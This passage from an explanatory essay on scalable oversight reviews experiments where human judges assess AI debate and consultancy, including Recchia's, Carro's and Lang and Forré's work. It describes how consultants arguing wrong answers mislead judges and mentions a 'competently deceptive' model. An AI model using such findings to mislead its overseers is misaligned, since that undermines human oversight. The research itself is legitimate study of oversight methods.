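| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% | 4.7 points |

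Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The difference between debate and consultancy was larger among people with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 points, mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics, the difference was not statistically significant.

The detailed results imply that judges ended up with the consultant's answer about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. The difference, about 0.21, measures how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. When a consultant argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge gave it up about half the time. In the debates, judges chose the right side 70.1% of the time and the wrong side 29.9%, a difference of 0.40.

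These judges had some relevant knowledge, because most adults knew roughly what masks and vaccines do after years of news about the pandemic. The debaters added evidence, as in the experiments with hidden texts.

### Arguments for both answers

Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. An overseer normally sees the model's own answer, which is right more often. Researchers call this setup open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people judging a modern frontier model did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy.

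In a separate experiment from the one with freelancers, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions by talking to an OpenAI model from 2023. The model had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

Those who read both arguments finished at 73% accuracy and the others at 69%, while the model alone scored 75%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. But reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. On average, someone who began undecided would have ended up 74% confident in the model's answer after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

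They also studied 72 conversations in which someone chose the right answer although the model had originally preferred the wrong one. In 20 of them, the model simply argued for the right answer this time. In another 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. A model that is consistently wrong, or competently deceptive, would contradict itself far less often.

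Results from a small extra group in the experiment with freelancers suggest another approach. The ten people in this group researched the questions online without seeing GPT-4's answers, and were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who saw the answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment.

Suppose a freelancer working alone is right 73% of the time, GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree on about 62% of the questions, and 89% of those shared answers would be right. On the remaining questions, GPT-4 would be right only about 53% of the time, so the freelancer could send those to a specialist. Their mistakes are probably not fully independent, because some questions are hard for everyone. Still, the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer first lost much of this information, because that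 answer influenced their own.

As Recchia and colleagues point out, the knowledge that probably helped people in Bowman and colleagues' chatbot experiment will be less useful as models learn more.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested debate on subjects that most people know little about, with a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, arguing both sides. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror molecules and the 3D printing of human organs. Participants had to choose between a true statement and a false one that fitted a mistaken general belief. For example, one true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded research into them. Someone who thinks that nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to believe the false statement.

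Participants chose a statement, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again. The study includes 507 people in five experiments, but the main comparison is between 92 who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy.

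The number of people who changed their minds shows the difference more clearly:

| Procedure | Started wrong and changed to right | Started right and changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

After a debate, people were about three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. With a consultant, they were about equally likely to give up either. If the debates had only made people guess again, far more of those who started with the right answer would have given it up.

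The final accuracy is less impressive. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished with 53 right answers out of 92, a score that guessing would match or beat about 9% of the time. The improvement came mostly from people who had started with the mistaken general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by about 9 points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists verify them.

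Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to new statements. Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then judged a different pair on the same topic. For example, after reading about the 1970s ban, a participant might have to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Of these debate experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether the judges learned anything.

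Participants were right 58.4% of the time on the new pair, compared with 50.6% on the pair they had judged before the debate, but the final score was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, since people did about equally well whether or not the final question matched the debate. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. An experiment would need roughly 300 judges to reliably distinguish a true score of 58% from guessing. It should also include a group that answers the second question without reading a debate.

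Even a clear improvement might only show that people had learned a fact. Someone who reads that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 can work out, without learning a new concept, that the accident in 2000 probably involved a commercial flight.

Combining judges may be a simple way to improve accuracy. When the researchers put participants into groups of three after the fact and took a majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Discussion did not help. People who talked in small groups after a debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Confidence also helped in deciding which verdicts to accept. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or higher were right 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgements.

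Debate gave mixed results when weaker models replaced the human judges. With no false belief planted beforehand, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

### Allowing for an overseer's mistaken beliefs

Lang and Forré proposed in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) that developers could also account for an overseer's mistaken beliefs when they interpret her feedback. Suppose the manager approves a reading because she wrongly believes that the model compared it with the letter from the eye clinic. Ordinary training would reward the model for what it actually did. A developer who knew what she believed could infer that she wants the model to consult the letter, and reward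 it for doing that.

This requires an accurate account of her beliefs, and she must be able to notice some difference between good and bad behaviour. If right and wrong readings look the same to her, her approvals of them can't reveal that she prefers the right ones, although her verdicts on easier cases might. The method is meant to work out what the manager wants, so that a system with the relevant knowledge can act on it. It can't determine whether a vein is beaded. The proposal is mainly theoretical.

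### Which tacit judgements a lay judge could settle

Goldman set aside people whose expertise is a skill, such as violinists and billiards players, and concentrated on people with superior knowledge of a subject, though he acknowledged that there is no sharp boundary between the two. An ophthalmologist reading a photograph has both kinds of expertise. The ophthalmologist's skill is a problem for debate because the systems need claims to argue against. If one system can only assert that a vein looks beaded and the other that it doesn't, the manager learns nothing from the disagreement.

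A lay judge could still make some of these judgements. With day-old chicks, for example, one debater could point to the bead and let the judge see whether it bulges, and the other could object if that was the wrong spot. This would work for ordinary chicks but not for the rare, misleading types.

In chess, the debaters could play out their disagreement. A beginner can't see why AlphaZero provokes a weakness in front of the king, but knowing only the rules, she can watch two strong programs play many games from each disputed move and count the wins. She would then have good evidence of which move is better, though she might still have no idea why.

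For retinal photographs, the debaters could argue with examples. Each system would search a collection of veins that specialists had already labelled and present the one most like the disputed vein. Its opponent could answer with a closer match with the opposite label. The manager would only have to judge which veins look most alike. The debates described here used written arguments, so they can't show whether this would work. It could easily fail, because a novice doesn't know which similarities matter.

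Debate is least promising when an expert weighs several features together without a rule. In the experiments with striped discs, a disc belonged to one category if its stripes were more tilted than they were wide. One debater could truthfully point out that the stripes are steeply tilted, and the other that they are wide. Neither would have a mistake to expose, and the answer depends on how tilt and width compare, which the novice can't see. If venous beading turns out to be this kind of judgement, the manager will learn more by checking which of the two models has been right more often about similar photographs.
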